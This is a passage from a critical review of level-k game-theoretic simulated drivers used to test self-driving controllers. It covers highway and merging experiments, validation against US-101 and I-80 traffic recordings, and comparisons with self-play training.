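- c (safety) is −1 if another car enters the driver's safe zone, a box of 6 by 2 metres around the car, and 0 otherwise
- v (speed) measures how far the driver is above or below 80 km/h, on a scale from −2 to 2
- h (headway) is −1, 0 or 1 when the car ahead is close, nominal or far
- e (effort) is 0 for carrying on, −5 for hard braking or hard acceleration, and −1 for any other action.

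A driver at top speed on a clear road earns 11 points per step, so the penalty for one violation of the safe zone cancels the reward from about 900 such steps. Li and colleagues set the weights by hand, and note that a more aggressive driver would have different ones. They also forbid lane changes outright when a car in the target lane is alongside, or is close and approaching.

The level-0 driver brakes gently if the car ahead is at a nominal distance and approaching, or close and staying at the same distance. It brakes hard if that car is close and approaching, and otherwise keeps its speed. It never changes lanes or speeds up.

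Because of this limited view, two moments can look identical to the driver and still turn out differently, depending on a car the driver cannot see. Ordinary Q-learning then loses its guarantees, so Li and colleagues used the algorithm from the 50-pilot study, which still reaches at least a local optimum. They randomly varied the number of surrounding cars, from an empty road to a nearly full one, to expose the learner to many situations. In situations that still came up too rarely during training, they had the trained drivers, including level-2 drivers, follow the level-0 rule.

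Li and colleagues trained only levels 1 and 2, because laboratory studies rarely find level-3 players. They then ran 10,000 drives of 200 seconds for each driver at each of several traffic densities and measured the violation rate, the share of drives in which a car entered the safe zone. The level-2 driver, surrounded by level-1 cars, had a higher violation rate than the level-1 driver, surrounded by level-0 cars. They think this is because level-1 traffic is harder to predict. Level-1 cars change lanes, but the cars a level-1 driver meets in training never do. The two rates come from different kinds of traffic, so they don't show that level-2 drivers are worse.

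### Two self-driving controllers in mixed traffic

The simulator was meant to test software that drives a car. Li and colleagues adapted two controllers from earlier research. Both had originally decided only when to change lanes, and the team gave them the same seven actions as the simulated drivers.

One controller treats driving as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. The self-driving car is the leader, and the two cars immediately behind it are the followers. The controller scores each action by the room it would have ahead and the gap it would leave behind, and picks the action that scores highest if the followers respond in the way that is worst for it.

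The other controller searches a decision tree two actions deep, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 possible sequences, and scores each sequence with the reward formula used to train the level-k drivers. It assumes that all other cars will keep their lane and speed.

Both controllers take over only when there is traffic nearby. The car accelerates on a clear road and switches to the level-0 braking rule when another car gets too close.

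In traffic made up entirely of level-0 cars, neither controller had a single violation. Li and colleagues then filled the road with 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, the same laboratory-based shares that Musavi used for pilots. In this mixed traffic, both controllers had many violations. The decision tree was safer and faster than the Stackelberg controller, though it needed more computation. With 20 other cars on the road, the decision tree had a violation in 31.8% of the drives. At 80 km/h, a 200-second drive covers 2.8 miles, so this is roughly one violation every nine miles.

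Two situations caused many of the violations. In one, the controller pulls left to overtake just as the car in front pulls left to overtake something else. In the other, the controller and a car from the far lane move into the middle lane at the same moment. Human drivers have accidents in both situations. Neither can occur in a simulator whose cars never change lane, so the level-0 test revealed no problems. Violations rose with the number of cars but fell again on very crowded roads, where everyone drives slowly and stays in lane.

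The comparison makes a good case for testing with cars that react, but the violation rates are less reliable, because a violation may be the fault of the simulated humans. Li and colleagues reply that their level-k drivers have low violation rates compared with the controllers. However, they measured those drivers only in the traffic each had trained in, one level below its own. Nobody tested a level-1 or level-2 driver in the 10/60/30 mixture. Musavi's pilots did badly against others of their own level, so an unknown part of the 31.8% may come from level-1 drivers who mishandle one another.

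Li and colleagues also used the simulator to tune the decision tree. They varied two settings whose effect is hard to guess in advance. One is the weight of the first action relative to the second when the controller scores a sequence, and the other is the distance at which the emergency braking rule takes over. The score to maximise was

p₁ × (−violation rate) + p₂ × (average speed, on a scale from 0 to 1),

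where the user chooses p₁ and p₂ to trade safety against speed. When only safety counted, the best settings were a weight ratio of 2.5 and a distance of 23 metres, instead of the original 2 and 21 metres. They reduced violations from 31.8% to 27.5% of drives. The improvement is modest, and it holds for one assumed mixture of drivers. With a different mixture the best settings might be different too, so the method needs evidence of how real drivers behave.

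### Nine visible cars and a neural network

Albaba, Yildiz and colleagues (2019) made the first comparison with real drivers in *Stochastic Driver Modeling and Validation with Traffic Data*. They widened the road to five lanes and put more than 100 cars on it, but each driver still saw five neighbouring cars and learned with the same algorithm. Albaba and Yildiz then switched to deep Q-learning, which let them enlarge the driver's view.

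Their drivers see nine cars, because they also watch the nearest cars two lanes away on either side. If distances and speeds fall into three bins each, as before, there are 3¹⁸ × 5 = 1,937,102,445 possible observations, compared with 295,245 for five neighbours on a five-lane road. Training lasts for 5,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, so the learner experiences at most 500,000 observations, less than 0.03% of those possible. A table would stay almost empty, so the neural network has to generalise to the observations it hasn't experienced.

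Albaba and Yildiz trained two versions, one that receives the binned observations and another, which they call c-DQN, that receives exact distances and speeds. Training each level took about 20 hours on a single computer with a consumer graphics card, so levels 1 to 3 took about 60 hours.

The training road is a closed loop 600 metres long with five lanes. It holds 125 cars, or one for every 24 metres of lane, which is about the average density in the US-101 recording. The bins for the gaps between cars are also based on that recording. About half of the gaps on US-101 were between 11 and 27 metres, so this range is called "nominal". The actions are based on US-101 drivers too. For example, a driver who chooses to accelerate gets a random acceleration between 0.5 and 2.5 m/s².

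Albaba and Yildiz use the same level-0 rule as Li and colleagues, except that the car also speeds up if the road ahead is clear or clearing. Their rewards cover the same four goals but rate effort differently. Li and colleagues treat hard braking as five times as much effort as a lane change, while Albaba and Yildiz treat a lane change as twice as much effort as hard braking. Neither group estimated these numbers from real drivers.

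Albaba and Yildiz report far fewer crashes than earlier level-k highway models, and they credit the drivers' wider view, which removes blind spots. They also call the crash rates more realistic, since American drivers have about two crashes per million miles. The simulations can show that the new drivers crash less than the old ones, but they are too short to show that the drivers crash as rarely as people do. Albaba and Yildiz ran 100 drives of 100 seconds at each traffic density. Even at the speed limit of 55 miles per hour, the ego driver would cover only 153 miles across those drives, and all 125 cars together would cover about 19,000. At the real rate, a crash would happen about once every 500,000 miles.

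### Comparing the simulated drivers with 4,003 real ones

The US-101 recording covers 2,168 drivers between 7:50 and 8:05 a.m., and the I-80 recording covers 1,835 drivers between 5:00 and 5:15 p.m. Albaba and Yildiz compared each driver with their model in five steps.

1. Clean the data, for example by smoothing out impossible jumps in speed.
2. Translate each recorded moment into the simulator's terms, as a situation that the driver saw and one of the seven actions.
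3. For each situation that a driver was in at least three times, work out how often the driver took each action. Someone who was in a situation four times, carrying on twice and braking twice, has a policy of 50% carrying on and 50% braking there.
4. Compare these shares with the model's probabilities, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
5. Calculate the percentage of a driver's situations in which the model passes the test, and average it over all drivers.

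The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two running totals. Suppose there are only three actions, and the model carries on with a probability of 60%, accelerates with 20% and brakes with 20%. Its running totals are 60, 80 and 100%. The driver who carried on twice and braked twice has running totals of 50, 50 and 100%. The largest gap is 30 points, at the second action. Four actions drawn from the model itself would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time, so the driver's behaviour is consistent with the model and the model passes. Albaba and Yildiz reject the model only if this figure is below 5%.

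The researchers compared the level-k drivers with a benchmark that picks each of the seven actions with equal probability. They explain that any other model would have to give probabilities over the same actions, and that existing models are difficult to convert. In a 2021 master's thesis, *Predicting human behavior using static and dynamic models*, Albaba converted two standard traffic models. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. MOBIL is a lane-changing rule that weighs the driver's own gain against the inconvenience to others, according to a "politeness" setting. Albaba also included the group's earlier level-k drivers, who see five cars.

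The table gives the average percentage of situations in which each model passed the test. The columns differ in how many times a driver must have been in a situation for that situation to count.

| Model | US-101, 3 visits | US-101, 5 visits | I-80, 3 visits | I-80, 5 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, nine cars, exact distances | 76.7 | 72.7 | 71.5 | 64.5 |
| Level-k, nine cars, binned distances | 40.2 | 34.8 | 46.4 | 41.9 |
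| Earlier level-k, five cars | 60.9 | 54.3 | 36.0 | 30.7 |
| Random choice | 34.0 | 20.5 | 14.9 | 6.3 |
| IDM | 17.7 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| MOBIL, politeness 0 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

With exact distances, the level-k drivers beat random choice by 43 points on US-101 and 57 points on I-80, counting only situations with at least three visits. With binned distances, the lead is 6 points on US-101 and 32 on I-80. The lead is larger on I-80 mainly because random choice does much worse there.

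The drivers with exact distances resemble people far more closely than the drivers with bins. This seems to count against the original argument for bins, which was that people judge distances only roughly. Three bins may be coarser than human eyesight. The bins may also hurt the learning itself, because a driver that cannot tell 12 metres from 26 has to choose the same action for both.

The earlier five-car model did better than the binned nine-car model on US-101 and worse on I-80. The comparison is uneven, though, because the earlier model was scored on a filtered part of the data, as Albaba notes. The 2019 paper, for instance, skipped situations that came up fewer than three times in training.

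### How much a match proves

A match means that there was too little evidence to reject the model, and three visits seldom provide much evidence. Albaba and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, when they found that a "dumb policy" of choosing at random also passed in a reasonable share of situations. They attributed this to drivers having been in most situations only a few times, which made it hard for the test to reject anything.

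The figures in the table fit this explanation. When the minimum rises from three visits to five, every model passes less often, and the best level-k drivers fall from 71.5 to 64.5% on I-80. Albaba's thesis also reports a stricter test, which rejects a model when the probability is below 10% instead of 5%. The best model then passes in 68.2% of situations on US-101 and 63.0% on I-80. Nobody has tried a minimum of 20 or 50 visits, where the percentages would probably be lower still, since with enough data the test will reject any model that isn't exactly right. However, the model's lead over random choice grows from 43 to 52 percentage points on US-101 as the minimum rises, whereas it should shrink if the matches were only an effect of small samples.

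The order of the actions also affects the result, because the test uses running totals. Suppose a driver took the same action on all three visits and the model is random choice. If that action is first in the list of seven, a gap as large as the one observed would arise only 0.6% of the time, and the test rejects random choice. If the action is fourth in the list, the figure is above 40%, and the test does not reject it. The test makes sense for quantities with a natural order, such as speeds, but braking and moving left have no natural order.

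Three visits to the same situation are also probably not independent observations, though the test assumes they are. With 1.9 billion possible situations, a driver who is in the same one several times has probably just stayed in it from one moment to the next, so the visits may be a single decision recorded several times. In the version with exact distances, two moments are almost never identical, and Albaba and Yildiz do not explain how they decided that a driver had returned to the same situation.

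Even when the model passes, it may resemble the driver only loosely. In the matched situations on US-101, the thesis reports an average difference of 0.10 per action between the best model and the driver. This adds up to 0.7 over seven actions, so about 35% of the model's probability would have to move to other actions to match the driver. Some of this difference is due to chance, because three visits are too few to show reliably what a person usually does, but we cannot tell from the data how much is chance and how much is error.

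IDM and MOBIL both did worse than random choice. Engineers have used such models for years, so they are unlikely to describe traffic that badly. The more likely reason is that the test penalizes models that put most of their probability on a few actions. IDM returns one acceleration for each situation, so its probability is concentrated on one or two actions, and it fails as soon as the driver does something else. Random choice gives every action some probability, so it is harder to reject. Albaba also had to remove the car behind from MOBIL's calculation, which normally includes it, because the level-k drivers do not see that car. The level-k drivers' large lead over these two models is therefore weak evidence that they are better models of driving.

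Albaba and Yildiz trained drivers at levels 1 to 3, but their description of the test mentions only "the GT policy" (game-theoretical policy), without stating which level they compared with each recorded driver. They report results for "GT policies" in the plural, so a match with any level may have counted. If so, the level-k model had several attempts at each situation, while random choice had only one. Either way, the percentages do not show how many people drive at level-1 or level-2. An engineer needs those shares to fill a simulator with the right mixture of drivers, and the 10/60/30 shares still rest on laboratory games.

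Using US-101 data to set the bins and actions is a smaller problem. Albaba and Yildiz did not train the drivers on the recordings, and they did not use the I-80 data in the design. The best model's percentage is only five points lower on I-80 than on US-101, and the binned version did better on I-80. Still, both recordings show rush-hour traffic on Californian freeways, so they provide little evidence about fast, empty roads.

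The level-k drivers' score is more impressive because they never learned from human data. Their behaviour follows from a hand-written rule, a reward and the training loop. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, instead trained a neural network to imitate human drivers, using recordings from the same government programme. They aimed to reproduce human actions and to reduce how often the simulated car crashes or leaves the road, which matters in long simulations because small errors add up. A model can choose plausible actions at each moment and still drift into traffic that would not occur on a real highway. The tests on US-101 and I-80 cover only single moments, and neither Albaba and Yildiz nor Albaba's thesis compares the level-k drivers with an imitation model. It remains open whether reasoning levels predict drivers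 better than imitation does, or only better than chance.

### Levels between the whole numbers

With whole-number levels, a simulator has only three or four types of driver. *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes* (Yaldiz and Yildiz, 2022) gives an example in which, in the same situation, a level-0 driver turns right 80% of the time and a level-1 driver 15% of the time. A person who turns right 40% of the time fits neither level.

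Yaldiz and Yildiz estimate action probabilities between the levels with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that draws a smooth curve through known points. The known points are an action's probabilities at levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 in one situation, and the curve gives its probability at levels such as 0.6 or 2.3. In the example, a straight line between the two values would put 40% at about level 0.6. The method handles all seven actions together, because raising the probability of one must lower others. Sometimes a curve dips below zero, which is impossible for a probability, so the program shifts all the values up and rescales them.

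For each US-101 driver and each situation, the program searched the range from 0 to 3 for the level that best matched the driver's actions. It ran four searches of up to 50 steps, one starting from each whole number. With binned distances, the resulting model passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in 80.3% of situations. Models limited to whole-number levels had passed in 34.8% with binned distances and 72.7% with exact ones.

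Much of this improvement is due to the model's flexibility. Yaldiz and Yildiz say the result is not surprising, because their model can choose from infinitely many policies. The program also picks each driver's level using the same few actions on which it then scores the model. A stricter test would estimate a driver's level from some situations and predict the driver's behaviour in others. The 80.3% result shows that most drivers' action shares lie close to some point on the curve between level 0 and level 3, but not that knowing a driver's level helps to predict the driver's next action. A journal version followed as *Driver modeling using a continuous policy space* (2023).

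Yaldiz and Yildiz also wanted to keep the best-response relation between levels. They prove that if a driver's policy is a weighted blend of whole-number levels, the best response to it is the level just above the one with the largest weight. For example, the best response to a driver who is 70% level-1 and 30% level-0 is level-2.

The proof depends on a simplified payoff, in which a player earns 1 for being exactly one level above the opponent and 0 otherwise, however bad a mistake would be. In the two-car game from the start, level-0 goes and level-1 yields, so the blended driver goes 30% of the time. For the other car, going is worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 3 = −0.9, and yielding is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The best response is to yield, as level-1 does, but the best response under the theorem's payoff is level-2, which goes. The theorem is correct for that payoff, but it does not apply to roads,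 where a crash is far worse than a short wait. It also does not cover the fitted drivers in general, because the Gaussian process is not restricted to weighted blends.

The search also gives an estimate of drivers' reasoning levels. In the matched situations, most of the fitted levels were below 1.75, with 1.1 to 1.5 the most common range, followed by 0 to 0.9. Yaldiz and Yildiz conclude that people mostly drive as if the other drivers did not reason at level-1 or above, which they find consistent with the low levels in the guessing game. Level-0 behaviour is much more common here than in the laboratory, which they attribute to the starting rule. A level-0 driver who brakes and accelerates sensibly resembles a real person far more than a level-0 player who always guesses 50. If the estimate is right, a simulator with 30% level-2 drivers has too many of them.

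The estimate comes from a separate search in each situation, so the same driver can be assigned level 0.3 at one moment and level 1.4 at the next. Drivers may really change how far they reason as the traffic around them changes, or the fitted level may vary because it compensates for errors in the model. Separate fits for each situation are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

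## Highway merging with drivers that switch reasoning level

A driver who seems to be at level 0.3 at one moment and level 1.4 at the next may be adapting to the traffic. In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) built a simulated driver that changes level in this way. They trained drivers at levels 1, 2 and 3, and then one more driver whose only decision, every half second, is which of those three to copy. Musavi had already let simulated pilots change level when a conflict persisted, but Köprülü and Yıldız's driver learns from rewards when to change.

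### The merge and its two level-0 rules

Köprülü and Yıldız chose merging because it is harder than ordinary highway driving, as the driver has to change lanes before the ramp runs out. They copied the road layout from the I-80 recordings and reduced it to one main lane, 305 metres long, and an on-ramp. The two lanes run side by side for 145 metres, and then the ramp ends at a barrier. The recorded traffic was slow and dense, with an average speed of 9.78 m/s (35 km/h) and an average gap of about 13 metres. The simulated cars start at similar speeds. There are 4 to 28 of them, with at most seven on the ramp.

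Drivers on the main road can only change speed, while drivers on the ramp can also merge, which takes one half-second step. Each driver sees the car ahead, the nearest cars ahead and behind in the other lane, the distance to the end of the ramp, and its own speed and lane. The distances and speeds are exact, as in the version of Albaba and Yildiz's model that matched real drivers more closely.

The reward covers collisions, headway, speed and effort, as on the highway, with two additions. A driver loses a point for every step spent on the ramp, and gets a further penalty for passing up a gap or for not speeding up when the main road is clear. These terms were added because some learners stopped in a jam during training and stayed put after the traffic had moved on. Köprülü and Yıldız do not state the weights of the six terms, so readers cannot work out how much delay a driver would accept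 to avoid a crash.

The level-0 driver needs two rules, one for each lane. On the main road it looks only at the car in front. It brakes hard if that car is within 3 metres or if they would collide within four seconds at their current speeds, and brakes gently if they would collide within seven. It speeds up when the car ahead is pulling away and its own speed is below average, although an earlier line in the printed listing makes this condition impossible to meet, probably by mistake. The rule ignores the ramp, so a level-0 car never opens a gap for a merging car.

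On the ramp, the level-0 driver brakes in much the same way and merges partly by chance. At each step, the probability that it considers merging is the square of the fraction of the merging stretch it has covered, which is 25% halfway along and 56% at three quarters. In the last 23 metres it always considers merging. When it considers merging, it checks the nearest cars ahead and behind in the main lane, and merges if both are far away or at least four seconds from a collision.

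### Training in two stages

The first stage is the usual training loop. Each level has one network for both lanes, because the driver's lane is one of the network's inputs. Training begins with four cars on the road for 200 episodes. The number of cars then rises and falls in waves until the 5,000th episode, and varies at random for the last 1,000. On a laptop processor, training took about an hour and a half for level-1 and about three hours each for levels 2 and 3.

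Köprülü and Yıldız depart from a pure best response when they choose the final version of each driver. They took the last five saved versions, ran each one in traffic made up of its own copies, and kept the version with the fewest accidents. Their level-2 driver, for example, learned among level-1 cars, but they selected it for how well it avoids accidents among other level-2 cars.

In the second stage, the three trained networks stay fixed. A new DQN estimates the long-run reward of acting as a level-1, level-2 or level-3 driver for the next half second. The chosen level's network then picks the driving action. In each training episode, the road contains a random mixture of level-0 to level-3 cars.

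The switching driver chooses from what it sees at that moment and has no memory of what the other cars did. Unlike some controllers for intersections, it does not try to work out the levels of the cars around it. Köprülü and Yıldız designed it this way because keeping a belief about every car would take too much computation in heavy traffic. "Level" therefore loses part of its meaning, since the switching driver assumes nothing about the others and uses the levels as three ready-made driving styles.

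### What happens away from the level below

Köprülü and Yıldız tested each driver in 1,050 episodes per type of traffic, 150 for each of seven traffic sizes. An episode ends when the ego driver leaves the road or collides. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision. The switching driver has no level below it, so its first cell has a dash.

| Driver | Among cars one level below | Among cars of its own kind | In mixed traffic, levels 0 to 3 |
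|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 37.1 |
| Level-2 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Level-3 | 2.8 | 4.68 | 6.1 |
| Switching | – | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Every fixed driver does best in the traffic it trained in. When the other cars are one level higher, the level-1 driver collides 14 times as often, the level-2 driver three times and the level-3 driver 1.7 times. Albaba and Yildiz had noted that a level-k driver may do badly against other levels, but their crash tests paired each driver only with the level below, which could not reveal this weakness.

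The fixed drivers have overfitted to one kind of traffic, a common problem in reinforcement learning with several agents. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) reports that agents trained with the same partners could not cooperate with a new one, and recommends training with a wide variety of partners. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a general scheme in which each new agent trains against a weighted mixture of earlier ones. Level-k training is the special case that puts all the weight on the latest policy, so nothing penalises a driver for relying on that policy's quirks.

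The level-1 driver's result in mixed traffic is worse than it first looks, because on average a quarter of the cars there are level-0, which it handles well. If its crash rate in mixed traffic were the average of its rates among the four levels, it would have to crash in about 63% of episodes among level-2 and level-3 cars. Alternatively, a mixture may be harder than any single kind of traffic. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, because the level-1 driver was never tested in traffic made up only of level-2 or only of level-3 cars.

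In mixed traffic, the level-2 driver had fewer collisions than the level-3 driver, so a higher reasoning level does not necessarily make a driver safer. The level-2 driver also did better in mixed traffic than among other level-2 cars, even though about three quarters of the cars there were at levels it had not trained with.

Köprülü and Yıldız also sorted the collisions in mixed traffic by type. Their published figures use percentages for level-1 and fractions for the other drivers. Converted to numbers of collisions, they are:

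| Driver | Hit the barrier | Merged into another car | Hit the car in front | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 0 | 40 | 350 | 390 |
| Level-2 | 2 | 21 | 18 | 41 |
| Level-3 | 7 | 30 | 27 | 64 |
| Switching | 0 | 3 | 13 | 16 |

Almost all of the level-1 driver's collisions were with the car ahead, so it mainly failed at following other cars, not at merging. This may be because it trained behind cars that brake by a fixed rule, while drivers at other levels brake differently. The switching driver improved on the level-2 driver mostly in merging, with 3 collisions instead of 21. The difference in collisions with the car ahead, 13 against 18, is small enough to be chance.

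### Switching or the training mixture

Köprülü and Yıldız conclude that drivers who adapt by choosing among human reasoning levels do better than drivers with a fixed level. The table does not establish this, because the switching driver trained in the same random mixture of levels 0 to 3 that the mixed test uses. The fixed drivers had each trained with one level and first met the mixture in the test. They do badly outside their training traffic, so this difference in training might by itself explain the gap between 1.5% and 3.9%.

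The switching driver's 1.2% among its own copies is better evidence, since it had not trained with switching drivers. But those copies drive only as level-1, level-2 or level-3, all of which were in its training mixture, and Köprülü and Yıldız also chose the final version by running it against itself.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that switching is what matters. Suppose that in some situation the switching driver acts as a level-1 driver 30% of the time and as a level-2 driver 70% of the time, and that level-1 drivers merge 10% of the time there and level-2 drivers 60%. The switching driver then merges 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 45% of the time. An ordinary driver that sees the same things could learn to merge 45% of the time directly. The same holds in every situation, so the best ordinary policy earns at least as much reward as the best switching policy, and switching can help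 only by making a good policy easier to find.

The missing control is therefore an ordinary DQN driver that chooses among driving actions and trains in the same mixture, with the same reward and the same way of selecting the final version. The mixture explains the result if this driver also collides in about 1.5% of episodes, whereas switching explains it if the rate stays near 4%. For a fair comparison, the control should train for about ten and a half hours, because the switching driver builds on three drivers that had already taken seven and a half hours to train. Bouton and colleagues trained merging drivers on a mixture without switching, but on a different road, so their collision rates can't serve as this control.

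Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this control in another game. In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, they simulated two pursuers chasing one evader among buildings. They trained nine levels of pursuer, each against the evader one level below. Like the driving policies, these were specialised. Against the evader it had trained with, each policy won on average 32% more often than the other pursuer policies did. The researchers then trained a switching policy that chooses among the nine at every step, and an ordinary policy that chooses its moves directly. Both faced the same mixture of evaders.

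The two methods ended with about the same reward, but the switching policy needed 60% fewer training steps. That count excludes the steps used to train the nine levels. Kalanther and colleagues consider this fair because both methods need the level-k evaders to practise against, and producing those evaders means training pursuers too. They also found the switching policy often did not choose the pursuer trained for the evader it was facing. Late in the chase, it picked that pursuer no more often than random choice would. So the levels were useful as a set of skills, even when the policy did not match them to the opponent's level.

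This result may not carry over to merging, because it comes from a pursuit task and the pursuers remember the chase so far, while the switching driver has no memory. If it does, the ordinary driver trained in mixed traffic would be about as safe as the switching driver but would take longer to train.

A second check would be to change the mixture of reasoning levels after training. Köprülü and Yıldız drew the four levels with equal probability, a convenient assumption not based on measurements of real drivers. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, still describes estimating the shares from real driving as something researchers could do. Yaldiz and Yildiz's estimates suggest that most people drive at level 0 or 1, and a simulated driver tuned to equal shares might do worse among them.

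### Collisions per mile

Köprülü and Yıldız present the lower collision rates as a step toward realism. The benchmark in this line of research is Albaba and Yildiz's figure of about 2 crashes per million miles for American drivers. An episode covers at most 305 metres, or 0.19 miles, so 1,050 episodes cover at most 199 miles. In that distance, the switching driver had 16 collisions in mixed traffic, which is about 80,000 per million miles, or 40,000 times the American rate. The level-1 driver had about two collisions per mile.

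US crash data support the real figure. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, reports 39,254 deaths in its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), at a rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. Police reported 6.18 million crashes that year, or 1.9 per million miles. The National Safety Council estimates 13.1 million crashes including unreported ones, or about 4 per million miles. The switching driver's collision rate is about 20,000 times even that higher rate. Merging in a rush-hour jam is surely riskier than average driving, and many of the simulated collisions would be minor bumps, but neither can plausibly explain such a large difference.

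Like Albaba and Yildiz's crash tests, this test was far too short to show that a driver is as safe as a person. The collision rates are useful for ranking the simulated drivers against one another, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to test self-driving software among those drivers. At a collision rate of 1.2%, even a road full of switching drivers would have a crash for about every 83 cars that passed through, before any self-driving car joined.

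## Merging in dense traffic by training against all lower levels

In 2020, Bouton and colleagues trained merging drivers in mixed traffic, without switching between levels. They wanted a single automated driver that could get through a traffic jam, and they used the levels as a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult training environments.

### A blocked lane and two-metre gaps

Dense traffic rarely has a gap to merge into, so a driver has to make one. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019), a forerunner of this work, gave each car on the main road a hidden cooperation level c between 0 and 1. A car yielded if the merging car's time to the merge point was less than c times its own. With c = 0.5, a car four seconds from the merge point yielded only to cars that would get there in under two seconds. Merging drivers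 collided less often when they knew or could estimate c. A DQN driver that saw only positions and speeds collided in 2% of 1,000 test runs, while a driver that also knew each car's c and one that estimated it from how the cars moved each collided in about 0.6%.

In the 2020 scene, a broken-down car blocks one of two lanes, and the ego driver has to change lanes to get past. The gaps between cars range from 1 to 6 metres and are often about 2, and the cars start at 1 to 2 m/s. Training uses 10 to 50 cars, and the tests always use 50.

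Every half second, the driver picks a target speed of 0, 3 or 5 m/s and either stays in its lane or changes lane, which makes six actions. IDM, the car-following model from the highway comparison, converts the target speed into an acceleration, so the car brakes behind others without having to learn to. A rule requiring a safe gap for lane changes would usually leave the car stuck, so there is none, and the driver mainly has to learn when to push into the next lane.

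It earns 1 for passing the broken-down car, loses 1 for a collision, and gains 0.01 for each step in the open lane. It also receives a small penalty for driving above or below its desired speed. If the only alternative is to stay stuck, forcing a merge increases its expected reward whenever the merge is more likely to succeed than to end in a crash. Li and colleagues' highway reward discouraged such risks far more strongly.

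The level-0 drivers use an extended IDM to set their speed and MOBIL to decide when to change lanes. Each car gets its own random settings, such as a desired speed between 2 and 5 m/s and a chance between 0 and 100% of yielding to a car that pushes in. So even the level-1 driver trains among many kinds of drivers, whereas the highway systems gave all level-0 cars the same rule.

### Five rounds of training

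The odd levels learn to merge, and the even levels learn to keep their lane while other cars merge into it. To train each level k, the program draws the levels of the surrounding cars uniformly from 0 to k−1 and puts each car in the lane that suits its task.

| Level in training | Task | Levels in the blocked lane | Levels in the open lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merge | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Keep lane | 0, 1 | 0 |
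| 3 | Merge | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| 4 | Keep lane | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2 |
| 5 | Merge | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 4 |

The level-3 driver still meets level-0 cars, so it cannot count on everyone behaving like the latest policy.

To save time, each driver starts from the network of the previous level with the same task. Level-3 starts from level-1, for example, and level-5 from level-3. Each round lasts about an hour, so the level-5 driver has had about three hours of training at merging.

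### What the levels achieved

A test run succeeds if the driver reaches the open lane and stays there for five seconds. It fails if the driver collides or is still in the blocked lane after 40 seconds. Bouton and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination of driver and traffic. "Level-5 traffic" means a mixture of drivers from levels 0 to 5.

The level-0 driver did badly because MOBIL was designed for lighter traffic. Levels 1, 3 and 5 all succeeded in more than 90% of runs, whatever the traffic. Levels 3 and 5 did better than level 1 in higher-level traffic, even when the level-3 driver faced cars of levels 3, 4 and 5, which were not in its training. Level 5 was hardly better than level 3, so Bouton and colleagues suggest that higher levels may be unnecessary for this task.

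No learned driver got its collision rate down to 2%. The proposed fixes are to add an emergency brake or refine the reward. In 500 runs, a 2% rate is ten collisions, which chance could produce if the true rate were anywhere between about 1 and 4%. The tests can show that the drivers are unsafe, but they cannot rank drivers whose collision rates differ by about a percentage point.

### Depth, practice or variety

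Bouton and colleagues conclude that the curriculum produces a more efficient and more general driver than standard reinforcement learning. The standard driver in their comparison is the level-1 driver, which already succeeds more than 90% of the time, so the curriculum can have raised the success rate by only a few percentage points.

It is also unclear which part of the curriculum is responsible. The level-3 driver reasons two steps further than the level-1 driver, but it has also practised merging for twice as long and in more varied traffic. Bouton and colleagues did not run two tests that would help separate these effects. One is to keep training the level-1 driver among level-0 cars for another two hours, which would show how much practice alone contributes. The other is to train a level-3 driver against only level-2 cars, which would show whether deeper reasoning helps without the mixture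 of levels.

The small gain from level-3 to level-5 fits all three explanations. Practice helps less as a driver gets better. The traffic also changes less, as the table shows. Between levels 1 and 3, the open lane gains its first learned drivers. Between levels 3 and 5, it gains only level-4 drivers, who learned the same task as level-2 drivers in similar traffic and probably drive much like them.

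Evidence from the same year suggests that depth of reasoning may not be needed. In *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, Tang (2020) simulated a zipper merge, in which some cars join the highway just where others leave it. Tang first trained a driver among rule-based cars and found that it adapted too closely to their habits. Tang then replaced some of these cars with earlier versions of the learned driver, adding newer versions as training went on. The rate of successful merges rose from 63% to over 98%.

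Tang's procedure is almost the same as the curriculum, but it treats the saved drivers only as a growing collection of training partners and assumes nothing about how many levels of reasoning people use. Tang's driver kept practising while its traffic became more varied, so this study doesn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of variety either.

### 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

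Tang kept old versions of the policy in the traffic, whereas in the stricter form of self-play every learning car runs the current policy. The largest published test of the stricter form is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple.

Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. One neural network controls them all. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At their estimate of under $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000. Albaba and Yildiz's highway drivers had at most 500,000 training steps per level, while the Gigaflow policy had a trillion.

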